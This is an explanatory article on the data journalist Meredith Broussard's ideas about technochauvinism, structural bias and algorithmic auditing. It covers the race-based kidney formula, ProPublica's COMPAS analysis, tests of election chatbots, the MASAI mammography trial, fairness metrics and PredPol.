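# Meredith Broussard on algorithmic auditing, accountability reporting and public interest technology

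## Who is Meredith Broussard, and what does she mean by public interest technology?

Meredith Broussard is an American data journalist who investigates how software affects people. She is a professor at New York University's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute and research director of the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology, which promotes technology for the public good. She is best known for two books, *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) and *More than a Glitch* (2023), in which she argues that software reflects the prejudices of the society that produces it, and that programmers cannot remove those prejudices just by patching the code. She proposes journalism that investigates algorithms, audits of systems in use, technology built for the public, and legal limits on the riskiest uses. She presented her arguments to Congress in 2021.

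Broussard began as a computer scientist. When she studied the subject at Harvard, she recalled in The Markup's *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), only six women were majoring in it at a university of 20,000 students, and she knew two of them. She went on to develop software at Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, then left the field because, as she told Van Ness (2022) in *Getting Curious with Jonathan Van Ness & Meredith Broussard*, she could not deal with the sexism. She later worked as a features editor at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, according to NYU Journalism's *Meredith Broussard*. Broussard (2025), in *Investigating AI*, her doctoral thesis at the University of Westminster, says she discovered data journalism in about 2011 and defines it as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories. She also has a professional stake in algorithmic auditing,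 one of the remedies she proposes. Broussard (2023) discloses that she has consulted for ORCAA, an auditing firm, and helped it build an auditing platform.

Three technical terms recur in her work. An algorithm is a set of steps for completing a computation, much like a recipe. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer finds mathematical patterns in many examples, called training data, and uses those patterns to make predictions or decisions.

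### Technochauvinism

Broussard coined "technochauvinism" in her 2018 book for the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions. Her best illustration comes from her own reporting on why pupils in Philadelphia's public schools were failing the state's standardised tests. As a former test-prep teacher, she first thought of writing a program to help them do better. Then she noticed that the companies writing the tests also wrote the textbooks, so a child who had the right book had the material. She instead built a program to compare the books each school held with the books its pupils needed, and found that the schools had far too few and no budget to buy more. Meanwhile, she told Van Ness, schools were spending money on classroom technology and using it badly.

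Broussard's rule is to use the right tool for the task. She does not object to computers themselves, since it took fairly elaborate software to establish that the children needed books. She accepts that a computer system can replace a paper process, provided that people who cannot use the computer still have a low-tech alternative. The public benefits systems she criticises lack one, so applicants who cannot get past the software give up and go without benefits.

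Technochauvinism, the assumption that computers are always better, is more useful as a description of conduct than of belief, because few officials would say outright that they hold it. An agency acts on the assumption when it buys a system without comparing it with the cheaper alternative, then closes the counter where people used to ask for help, whether or not anyone there believes it.

Some of Broussard's scepticism about AI's abilities has dated. In June 2023 she told Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer. Then She Ran an Experiment*, that she was willing to believe large language models were useful for something but did not yet know what, which few people would say in late 2026. But her argument against technochauvinism does not depend on AI being weak. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023), she rejects the idea that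 AI should spread everywhere once its biases are fixed, because she does not want mathematics to govern every kind of decision. She gives the example of predicting students' grades. As a teacher, she wants to leave room for a student to change, and a more accurate forecast would not create that room.

### Glitch, bug and structural bias

The title of Broussard's 2023 book, *More than a Glitch*, refers to a distinction programmers make between glitches and bugs. In her usage, a glitch is a brief problem that may never recur, so a developer can ignore it. A bug makes the software fail and should be fixed. Broussard objects that when software treats people unequally by race, gender or disability, its makers tend to call the problem a glitch. She thinks even "bug" often understates the problem, because it implies that the software mostly works. Structural bias comes from the society, data and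 design choices behind a system, and it can be present when the code does exactly what its developers intended.

Gender in databases shows the difference, because none of the code involved is broken. In the 1990s Broussard's teachers taught her to store gender as a single binary value, fixed for life. Memory was expensive and a binary value used little of it, and most people thought there were only two genders and that nobody changed theirs. Changing one web form today is easy, but Broussard explained in Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023) that schools, banks and insurers run enormous old systems that their owners extend and seldom revise, and any new system has to exchange data with them.

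Telling the two apart in a single case can be impossible. In late 2021 Sujin Kim, a student at the University of Michigan, took the GRE, a graduate admissions test, under remote-proctoring software. When her scores didn't arrive, she spent four days trying to get through by phone before she learned of a security hold, apparently over her identity photograph. She later worked out that facial recognition had done the checking. Kim thought her face had been out of the frame. Broussard suspected racial bias in the software, and cited a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that such systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. But that figure is for false matches between different people, whereas Kim's problem was that the software failed to confirm her identity. Broussard accepts that both explanations were plausible.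 Only a pattern across many people could settle the matter, and her remedies rely on reporters and auditors to collect such patterns.

### The kidney formula

Her clearest example of structural bias is a formula for kidney function that involves no AI. Doctors usually estimate kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood and putting the level into a formula along with the patient's age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a low number means failing kidneys. Until recently, the formula in common use in the United States also multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. The rationale was that Black people have more muscle, and therefore more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. Broussard calls that assumption false and, drawing on Dorothy Roberts's work on race-based medicine, traces it to slavery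 and the fetishising of Black men's strength.

The multiplier delayed when Black patients began to build up waiting time for a donated kidney. An American adult who is not on dialysis starts to build up that time when eGFR falls to 20. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex both had an unadjusted estimate of 18, the white patient would qualify, but the Black patient's estimate would be multiplied by 1.16 to give 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.2. If eGFR fell by three points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.2 would take about eleven months. Waiting time weighs heavily in deciding who gets the next kidney, so the late start would leave the Black patient at a lasting disadvantage.

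Suppose a hospital trains a model on its old records to flag patients who are ready for referral. The training data would include the inflated eGFR figures as if they were accurate, and the model would learn to imitate past referrals that doctors based on those figures. Deleting the race column would not help, because the multiplier is already included in the eGFR figures. The model would therefore tend to flag Black patients late, even though its code would contain no reference to race.

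American medicine has since dropped the multiplier. In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets national transplant rules, barred hospitals from using race-adjusted estimates to list patients. From January 2023 it also required kidney programmes to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time. By mid-March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging two years.

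This history supports Broussard's argument, with the qualification that structural bias does sometimes sit in one removable line of code. Removing a multiplier is about as quick as a code update can be. The hard part was getting two professional bodies to agree that the line was wrong, and then having staff at every transplant programme go back through each patient's old laboratory results. Hospital records from before the change still hold the inflated numbers, and a developer who trains a model on them without recalculating could bring the delay back.

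### Technology for the public

When asked in 2022 what gave her hope, Broussard named public interest technology. She defined it to The Markup as "creating technology in the public interest". Her two examples were building better government technology and conducting algorithmic accountability investigations, which is journalism that examines how algorithms shape decisions and whom they harm. She also counts audits as part of the field. The grouping is unusual because it includes both people who build systems such as benefits websites and people who expose bad ones.

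Broussard's idea of better government technology includes systems that people can get through. She and Van Ness discussed signing up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act on a website that crashed and lost people's answers. She pointed out that most people can handle a paper form.

Broussard considers upkeep as important as invention. She writes that every system "needs to be updated, staffed, and tended" as the world changes, though many buyers imagine they can install one and forget it. Police gang databases are one example. A sociologist, Jeff Lane, told her that people tend to age out of gangs. She guessed that nobody was deleting their names from the databases, and her reporting confirmed that there was no requirement to do so. Another example is Bailiwick, a tool she built to help reporters find stories in campaign finance records. It took a year to make and held 94.2 million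 records by January 2017. That summer the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data feed, and she shut the tool down, as often happens when a grant pays only for building.

Governments struggle to staff this work. Jenny Toomey and Latanya Sweeney report in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that 27 percent of US federal IT job announcements (1,443 posts) went unfilled in 2021. They compare digital technology with early cars, which became tolerable only after decades of work on roads, speed limits, seat belts and inspections.

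Broussard also wants a wider range of people to build technology. She told Van Ness that designers leave out ways of living they have not thought of, and described a student without eyeballs whom facial recognition systems had trouble recognising as human. Public interest technology itself still needs a wider range of people. *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025) cites a 2018 survey in which some practitioners associated the label with a world that was "predominantly white, male, D.C.-focused, and funder-driven".

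Funders did much to establish the label "public interest technology." People had done similar work for decades, but the name took hold after 2016, when the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Mozilla and Open Society foundations set up $18 million in grants. A network of universities followed in 2019 and included 63 American institutions by 2024, according to Knodel and colleagues. The model was public interest law, which grew through law school clinics, nonprofit firms and eventually federal money for legal aid.

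NYU belongs to that network through the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology, where Broussard is research director. The Alliance is part of the university's Center for Faculty Advancement and says its mission is to turn interdisciplinary research into action and influence how society governs technology. Its projects include a convention and career fair, a public interest technology institute, workshops on writing opinion articles and a carbon removal challenge. It also advertises executive education on liability, ethics and AI. The Alliance lists Broussard in a core team that coordinates collaborations, supports faculty research and oversees community engagement, but it doesn't describe her individual duties or credit her with particular projects. There is also little evidence of activity in 2026, as the newest dated item on the Alliance's home page is a profile of a faculty member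 from September 23, 2025.

### Whose interest?

Almost anyone can support "the public interest", and definitions of public interest technology tend to be circular. One working group's definition, quoted in *What is Public Interest Technology?*, from the University of Michigan's MIDAS, refers to applying technology expertise to "advance the public interest/generate public benefits/promote the public good", which repeats the same idea three times. In *Towards defining the public interest in technology*, Washington and Cheung (2024) ask the field to say who counts as the public and to acknowledge conflicts of interest. Anne Washington is writing from within the field, as a member of the NYU Alliance's advisory committee.

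Their historical example is Central Park. To build a park for everyone, New York seized the land of Seneca Village, a settlement of free Black property owners. At the time, the state required Black men to own $250 of property to vote. Ten of the city's 100 eligible Black voters lived in the village, and they lost the right to vote along with their homes. Washington and Cheung (2024), in *Public Interest*, add a digital example from Bengaluru, India, where the government put land records online in 2006 to wide praise. The project had good intentions and open data, so it would have passed most tests of public interest technology, but better-equipped people used the records to take land from those with little technical expertise.

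They also doubt that governments can hand public work to profit-seeking contractors without compromise. The software engineer Rishi Balakrishnan makes a related criticism of Broussard in *More Than a Glitch ft. Meredith Broussard*. He agrees with her diagnosis and her remedies, but observes that automating judgment is extremely profitable, so refuting technochauvinism as an idea doesn't remove the financial incentive to automate.

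The best reply to the problem of definition is to stop looking for a single public interest. Taylor Dotson (2025), in *Who Needs What Public Interest Technology?*, borrows from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who compared democracy to a busy crosswalk, where people with different destinations adjust to one another and get across without agreeing on where to go. On this view, technologists should be "thoughtful partisans" who are open about whose side they take. This describes Broussard's practice better than her own vocabulary does. She asks how a system could fail and for whom, and rarely argues from the good of the public as a whole. It also fits the legal model, since public interest lawyers represented people who could not pay and never claimed to represent everybody.

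The analogy with law fails in one respect. A lawyer for the poor has a client who can dismiss her and an opponent who will answer her in court, but a technologist who builds a benefits system on behalf of the poor usually has neither. Dotson concedes that some partisans have far more influence than others. Washington and Cheung would start from the people whom a design excludes, as disability campaigners did in the 1970s when they poured a concrete ramp at a Berkeley street corner without a permit. Kerb ramps later became a legal requirement, and people with pushchairs and luggage use them too. Seneca Village is a harder case because the city had to choose between the village and the park as planned, however it defined the public interest.

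## How does algorithmic accountability reporting work, and what can it show?

In an interview with The Markup, Broussard described algorithmic accountability reporting, the journalism that investigates algorithms, as a "computationally intensive subfield of data journalism". An investigation can still start from a simple observation. One of her models is a 2013 study of online advertising by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. Broussard said in a 2018 Los Angeles Times interview, *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, that people with Black-sounding names got ads for things like bail bonds, while someone called Christine got neutral ones. Sweeney noticed the difference because her own name is Latanya.

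Broussard says that she reports both "with and about" AI. Journalists who report with an algorithm use software to find a story about something else, as Broussard did when she built Bailiwick to search campaign finance records. Accountability reporting in the strict sense is reporting about an algorithm, which makes the software itself the subject, though reporters often have to write their own software to test someone else's.

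### Broussard's method

In her thesis, Broussard describes starting her work well before any programming. She reads press coverage and scholarly journals to learn which problems experts have already solved, and she interviews both amateurs and experts. The first interviews are for background, and the later ones follow a loose set of prepared questions. By the end, she wants to have one very specific question whose answer would add a little to what people know.

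She then picks a method to suit the question. If the answer depends on a tool that doesn't exist, she builds a prototype. If the question concerns other people's software, she usually reverse-engineers it, working out from the outside how it behaves. She studies the documentation, checks her conclusions in interviews and repeats the process until she is satisfied. She typically doesn't publish code from these stories, but she tries to link to the documentation. Finally, she explains the system in plain language so that more people can take part in decisions about it. She often puts herself in the story, and she prefers examples from household life to ones from *Star Trek*.

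Reporters can start investigating a system without any access to it. Broussard told MIT Technology Review that they can guess what is likely to go wrong and ask whether anyone has evaluated the system for bias by gender, ability or race. She said the answer is no most of the time.

Stacked Up, Broussard's program for finding textbook shortages in Philadelphia's schools, is an example of the prototype method. She also asked how much it would cost to fix the shortage at each school. She based the design on the expert system, an older kind of AI in which programmers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. The original expert systems were meant to reach conclusions by themselves, but hers only displayed the data so that a reporter could see which schools to investigate. She put the software online for other education reporters, and a group of University of Pennsylvania students later tried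 to turn it into a business.

Comparing two book lists gives good evidence of a textbook shortage, but much weaker evidence that the shortage affects test scores. A school that can't afford textbooks probably lacks other things too, and Stacked Up had no way to separate their effects.

### The COMPAS investigation

Broussard traces all work on algorithmic accountability in policing to Sweeney's study and to a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. They examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the work in enough detail for others to repeat it.

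The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They requested records for all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. They counted medium and high scores (5 and above) as predictions that a person would reoffend, and compared the predictions with what happened. The table shows the results for the two largest groups, with rearrest rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

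| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The story became famous for the finding in the third row. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score that marked them as a risk. The fourth row shows that among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been marked as lower risk.

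Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, based its reply on the last row. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under the name of equivant, the firm that now sells COMPAS, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argued that a higher score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, since roughly six in ten people who received one went on to reoffend. ProPublica agreed with that figure but said the disparity was in the incorrect predictions. Both can be right, because when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score generally can't equalise every kind of error at once.

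ProPublica's investigation showed that false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, but not that a given score overstated a Black defendant's chance of arrest. When Broussard told Vo, in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, that recidivism algorithms are racially biased, she was taking ProPublica's side of a dispute about what bias means. ProPublica also tested the scores against later arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that bias affects both the predictions and the test of them. Nor can the comparison show how many people judges kept in jail because of a score.

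The data were fairly reliable. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 percent had been matched to the wrong records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concedes that four of 10,985 defendants in one analysis had overlapping time periods, but says that removing them did not change the results.

### Chatbots and elections

Chatbots are harder to investigate than COMPAS because they have no fixed set of scores to request, so reporters have to ask them questions and judge the answers. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes a pilot that the newsroom ran in January 2024 with a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. More than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists spent a day in small teams, rating five AI models' answers to questions a voter might ask. The teams rated each answer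 by majority vote and judged half of the 130 answers inaccurate. According to Fortune (2024), four of the five models wrongly said that voter registration in Nevada closed weeks before election day, although the state has had same-day registration since 2019.

That spring, Broussard and three Proof News staff members designed a further test for 22 students in her data journalism class, held over two sessions of three and a half hours each. The four concluded that five major chatbots gave inaccurate information about the 2024 presidential election more than half the time. The 26 people involved spent a total of 320 hours on the test.

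Meta and Google had already objected to the January pilot, in which Proof News tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use. The companies said their consumer chatbots would do better on voting questions. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a March 2024 retest with six of the original questions, which gave their objection some support. Meta's and Google's consumer products now gave stock replies that sent people elsewhere, which were unhelpful but not wrong. In January, OpenAI's GPT-4 had said that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. In the retest, the consumer version of ChatGPT correctly said that state law forbids clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place.

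Chatbots have become much more accurate since 2024. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers. In the autumn of 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. Early in 2026 the researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses, although some of Google's were by then just lists of links. The answers still left things out. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 89 percent of cases and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 percent of its answers.

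A larger test found more mistakes. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, covering ten states they picked partly because the rules were changing or in dispute. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete. About 12 percent were outdated or wrong, including two in which Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. Most of the rest omitted something a voter would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its answers accurate and complete. In Spanish, the overall share fell to 55 percent.

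The percentages from 2024 and 2026 aren't strictly comparable because the questions and marking differed, but a fall from about half to about an eighth is too large for those differences to explain. The language gap is now the more useful finding for a reporter, because an English-only test like the January 2024 pilot could not have detected it. The objection about developer interfaces still applies, because de la Fuente and colleagues used them for five of the six models. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be chance.

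### One patient and a trial of 100,000

Broussard investigated software that reads mammograms after she developed breast cancer early in the pandemic. A note in her medical chart said that an AI had read one of her scans, and she wondered who had written the software and what biases it had. Once she had recovered, she ran her own mammograms through an open-source cancer detector, and it flagged the cancer.

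Broussard learned mostly about her own expectations. She told Vo that the program produced only one flat image with a suspicious spot circled, and a score from zero to one. The score was not a percentage chance of cancer. She had expected something more like a doctor's diagnosis, based on her whole medical record. According to MIT Technology Review, her surgeon thought the AI had been unnecessary because doctors already had a clear reading of the images.

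The experiment shows clearly what such a program does. It can't show how accurate the program is, since a detector that flagged every scan would have passed the same test. Researchers measure a detector's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, on many women with cancer, including cancers harder to see than Broussard's, which was obvious to her doctor. They measure its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, on many women without cancer. To find out whether AI improves screening, they also need a comparison group screened without AI.

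The Swedish MASAI trial had all of these. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its main result in *The Lancet* in January. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers wanted to know how many interval cancers followed. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

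HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ReachMD gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just within that limit. But the interval also includes 1, so they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

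The other results favour AI more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Sensitivity was higher with AI at every level of breast density. This begins to answer Broussard's question about bias, but results by density don't show how AI performs by race. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* recounts earlier results, in which AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and increased cancer detection by 29 percent without increasing false positives.

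In 2023 Broussard told Vo that cancer-detection AI was not yet good enough to replace doctors. MASAI did not test whether AI could replace them, because at least one radiologist still read each scan. It did show that AI can take over a large part of the second radiologist's work, which makes a better case for the technology than her experiment suggests. England began a larger study of nearly 700,000 women over three years in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

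### Independence, cost and power

The best argument for accountability reporting is that often nobody else has checked. Before the COMPAS story, ProPublica recounts, two researchers had reviewed 19 American risk-assessment tools and found that most had been through only one or two validity studies, frequently by the people who developed them. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, refused to share its calculations, which it called proprietary, and disclosed only basics such as its use of education and employment, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. ProPublica could still test the tool independently because its reporters had the scores and the arrest records.

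According to equivant, Northpointe began its own analysis of ProPublica's data because of the article and the national attention that followed. Readers went from having no analysis of these defendants to having two competing ones.

ProPublica's analysis depended on records held by a public agency in a state that releases them. A reporter who wants to test a private employer's hiring software can't use a records request to get the names of rejected applicants or find out how they would have performed. Even with a sheriff's records, ProPublica could measure the disparity but could not examine the formula to find the disparity's cause.

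Broussard told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that a high-level computational investigation takes ten times as long as a regular one, can involve more than a dozen people and might cost more than a million dollars. "Ten times" is her estimate as an experienced reporter. The million-dollar figure comes from the economist James Hamilton, who, according to Broussard's thesis, put the cost of one major ProPublica investigation at about that much over several years. Her own figure of 320 hours excludes time spent building the testing software, raising money and developing the method. As a freelancer, she has paid for investigations with grants, fellowships, contracts with news organisations, her university research budget and sometimes her own money.

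AI has reduced some of this labour. De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to classify the 600 answers to misleading questions, and people checked a 5 percent sample. For the 1,800 answers to ordinary questions, a model first flagged possible errors, but seven analysts did the final coding by hand.

Finally, reporters can't order anyone to fix what they find, and more money would not change that. Before its March 2024 retest, Proof News had given the AI companies examples of the questions their models got wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicly promised to direct people with voting questions to voter information websites, each naming a different one, though neither had set a firm date. In the retest, neither company's chatbot pointed to its promised website for any of the six questions, although ChatGPT did direct a voter who asked where to vote to a government site. Anthropic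 blamed "a couple of bugs" and OpenAI did not reply. Proof News could do nothing to hold either company to its promise except publish the results.

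## How is an algorithm audited, and how far can the result be trusted?

Broussard defines algorithmic auditing as examining an algorithm for bias or unfairness, then evaluating and revising it. An audit should end with a better algorithm, whereas a news investigation ends with publication. She calls auditing the best tool available for now, and adds that auditors rarely solve a problem on the first attempt.

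Broussard's account follows the practice of ORCAA, the auditing firm that Cathy O'Neil runs. O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* helped start the movement for algorithmic accountability. Broussard has consulted for the firm and helped it build a platform called Pilot.

### The steps of an audit

ORCAA's auditors begin by asking what it means for the algorithm to work, and how it could fail and for whom. An employer might say that software for screening job applications works if it saves recruiters time, while an applicant would want it to pick people who can do the job. The software could save time and still pick badly, so the auditors have to agree on what "work" means before they measure anything.

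Next they list the people for whom the system might fail. Broussard wants the list to include combinations of race, gender and disability as well as each category alone. Her model is "Gender Shades", a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) recount in *Making Algorithms Public* that all three were less accurate on faces that were both darker and more feminine. Separate averages for women and for dark-skinned people would have understated the problem.

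The auditors then choose a fairness metric and test the system. If the groups' results differ, someone has to decide whether there is a good reason. In *Explainable Fairness*, O'Neil (2022) suggests asking whether a characteristic other than race or sex could account for part of the gap, making a case for each one, and measuring again after adjusting for those people agree on. The result depends heavily on which characteristics they accept. An employer might show that the gap between men and women disappears after adjusting for years of unbroken employment. But using that measure disadvantages women who took time off to have children, and the calculation can't show whether the job requires unbroken employment.

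Finally, the developer revises the system and the auditors test it again. They have to keep testing, because the world changes and models decay.

Auditors can do all this by hand, by reading code, examining training data, running statistical tests and holding many meetings. An automated audit adds software that repeats the tests. Some of this software, such as AI Fairness 360, is free. ORCAA's *What We Do* describes Pilot as a cloud-based platform that measures bias using data from live systems or from tests, and that can infer people's gender and race. Inference helps when a company hasn't recorded those details, but wrong guesses put people in the wrong group and can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Software is well suited to repeated measurement, but people still have to decide what counts as working and which reasons for a gap are acceptable.

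Broussard starts by assuming that technology discriminates by default, an idea she takes from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and that AI works less well than people imagine. Both assumptions help an auditor notice problems, as long as she then runs a test the system could pass.

### Access and independence

In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or uses the system cooperates. External auditors, most of whom are journalists, lawyers or watchdog groups, usually have no access to code or trade secrets. State attorneys general, some of whom ORCAA has helped, have an advantage over other outsiders because they can subpoena code and data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also distinguishes between audits by a company's own staff and audits by a contractor it hires. Broussard's term "internal audit" covers both.

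Cooperation gives auditors better evidence, but it also lets the company negotiate what they examine. Pymetrics sells games for screening job applicants. A client's best employees play them, and the software looks for applicants who play similarly. According to Geiger and colleagues, Pymetrics gave the computer scientist Christo Wilson and his team its source code, documentation and internal data. The team confirmed that the company's own bias test worked correctly and that the models did not use demographic data directly. But the agreed scope left out whether the games measure anything relevant to a job and whether the software disadvantaged combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics staff co-authored the paper, and the company then advertised itself as independently audited. HireVue, which also sells hiring software, did not let its auditors examine its facial analysis.

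External auditors can choose their own questions but may not be able to answer them. ShotSpotter uses street microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police, and outsiders can't realistically test it by firing guns in the street. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) a confidential look at its source code, without any data. The ACLU declined because it lacked the resources and because code alone would not show whether the system worked. The MacArthur Justice Center instead examined 21 months of police records and found that 86 percent of responses to alerts ended with no reported crime. A report commissioned by ShotSpotter responded that someone could have fired a gun even when officers filed no crime report. The police records can't rule that out.

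An external audit can still change a product. Microsoft and IBM accepted the Gender Shades results and promised to improve. Geiger and colleagues report that a follow-up two years later found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems from the first study. This is good evidence that auditing can work, at least for a narrow fault that a company is willing to fix. The improvement did not satisfy critics of police surveillance, who did not want the police to have more accurate facial analysis. Broussard told MIT Technology Review that she also opposes facial recognition in policing.

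### Choosing a fairness metric

Broussard writes that there are about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and that they are mutually exclusive, so auditors must choose one for each kind of system. She is right that auditors must choose, but "mutually exclusive" is too strong, as a hypothetical hiring screen shows. The screen evaluates 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and group A has twice as many qualified applicants as group B.

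| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
| People selected | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 200 |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 20% | 6.7% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 25% |

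The screen meets two definitions of fairness, since precision is equal and qualified people have the same chance of getting through in either group. It fails two others, because an unqualified person is three times as likely to get through in group A as in group B, and group B's overall selection rate is half of group A's. The gap in selection rates would break the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's.

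A short calculation explains the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *r* the share of qualified people the screen selects, and *v* its precision. Per applicant, the screen selects *rp* qualified people. For every *v* qualified people it selects, it also selects 1 − *v* unqualified ones, so it selects *rp*(1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified people. Dividing by the unqualified share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the chance that an unqualified person gets through:

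*f* = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *r* and *v* are both 0.8, so *f* is 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 20 percent for group A and 6.7 percent for group B. If *r* and *v* are the same in both groups, *f* can match only when the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the screen never selects an unqualified person. A screen that selects no qualified people is a trivial exception. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores. Both papers cover particular combinations of definitions, and neither shows that all 21 definitions exclude one another.

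In the example, fixing one gap between the groups opens another. To give unqualified people in group B the same 20 percent chance of selection, the screen would have to select 150 of them instead of 50. Precision in group B would then fall to 57 percent, and the group's selection rate would rise only to 35 percent, below the 40 percent needed to meet the four-fifths rule.

Whether that is worth doing depends on where the label "qualified" comes from. If it comes from a fair test of skill, lower precision means hiring more people who can't do the job. If it comes from managers who undervalue people in group B, the group may have more than 250 qualified applicants, and the equal precision in the table means only that those managers would call the same share of selected applicants qualified in each group.

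Broussard concludes that all similar algorithms should be judged by the same metric. That would stop each vendor from choosing a test it already passes. But a regulator could require several metrics, and a single one would have hidden half of what the table shows. The dispute over COMPAS lasted as long as it did because each side had an accurate figure and preferred it to the other's.

### PredPol

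Broussard cites PredPol as a system that officials wrongly thought they could not audit. The software marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it predicted crime during a particular police shift. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles campaign group, demanded an audit. Its founder, Hamid Khan, told Broussard that in March 2019 the city's police inspector general had called PredPol too complex to audit. Broussard replied that an audit was possible and that the inspector general's office probably did not know how to do one.

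The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) does not support Khan's account. It does review PredPol, and the main difficulty it describes is bad record-keeping. The police had two systems for tracking how long officers spent in the boxes. For one district, one system gave 3,877 hours a year and the other 901. For another district, the figures were 9 and 373. The box with the most visits in January 2019 (458) contained a police facility. The office said that data like these made it difficult to draw conclusions about whether PredPol reduced crime. Broussard recommends more mathematical training for officials, but that would not have fixed the records.

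Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the coalition, also objected in MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* that the report ignored the effects of predictive policing on civil rights. She had better grounds for this complaint than for her other one, because the office studied officers' visits to the boxes but did not compare the software's predictions with the race or income of the people living there.

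Journalists later made the comparison from outside, using data they had found on an unsecured server. For *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), reporters at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police agencies and matched the locations to census data. In 20 of the 38 places, according to The Markup (2021), most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median area. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven.

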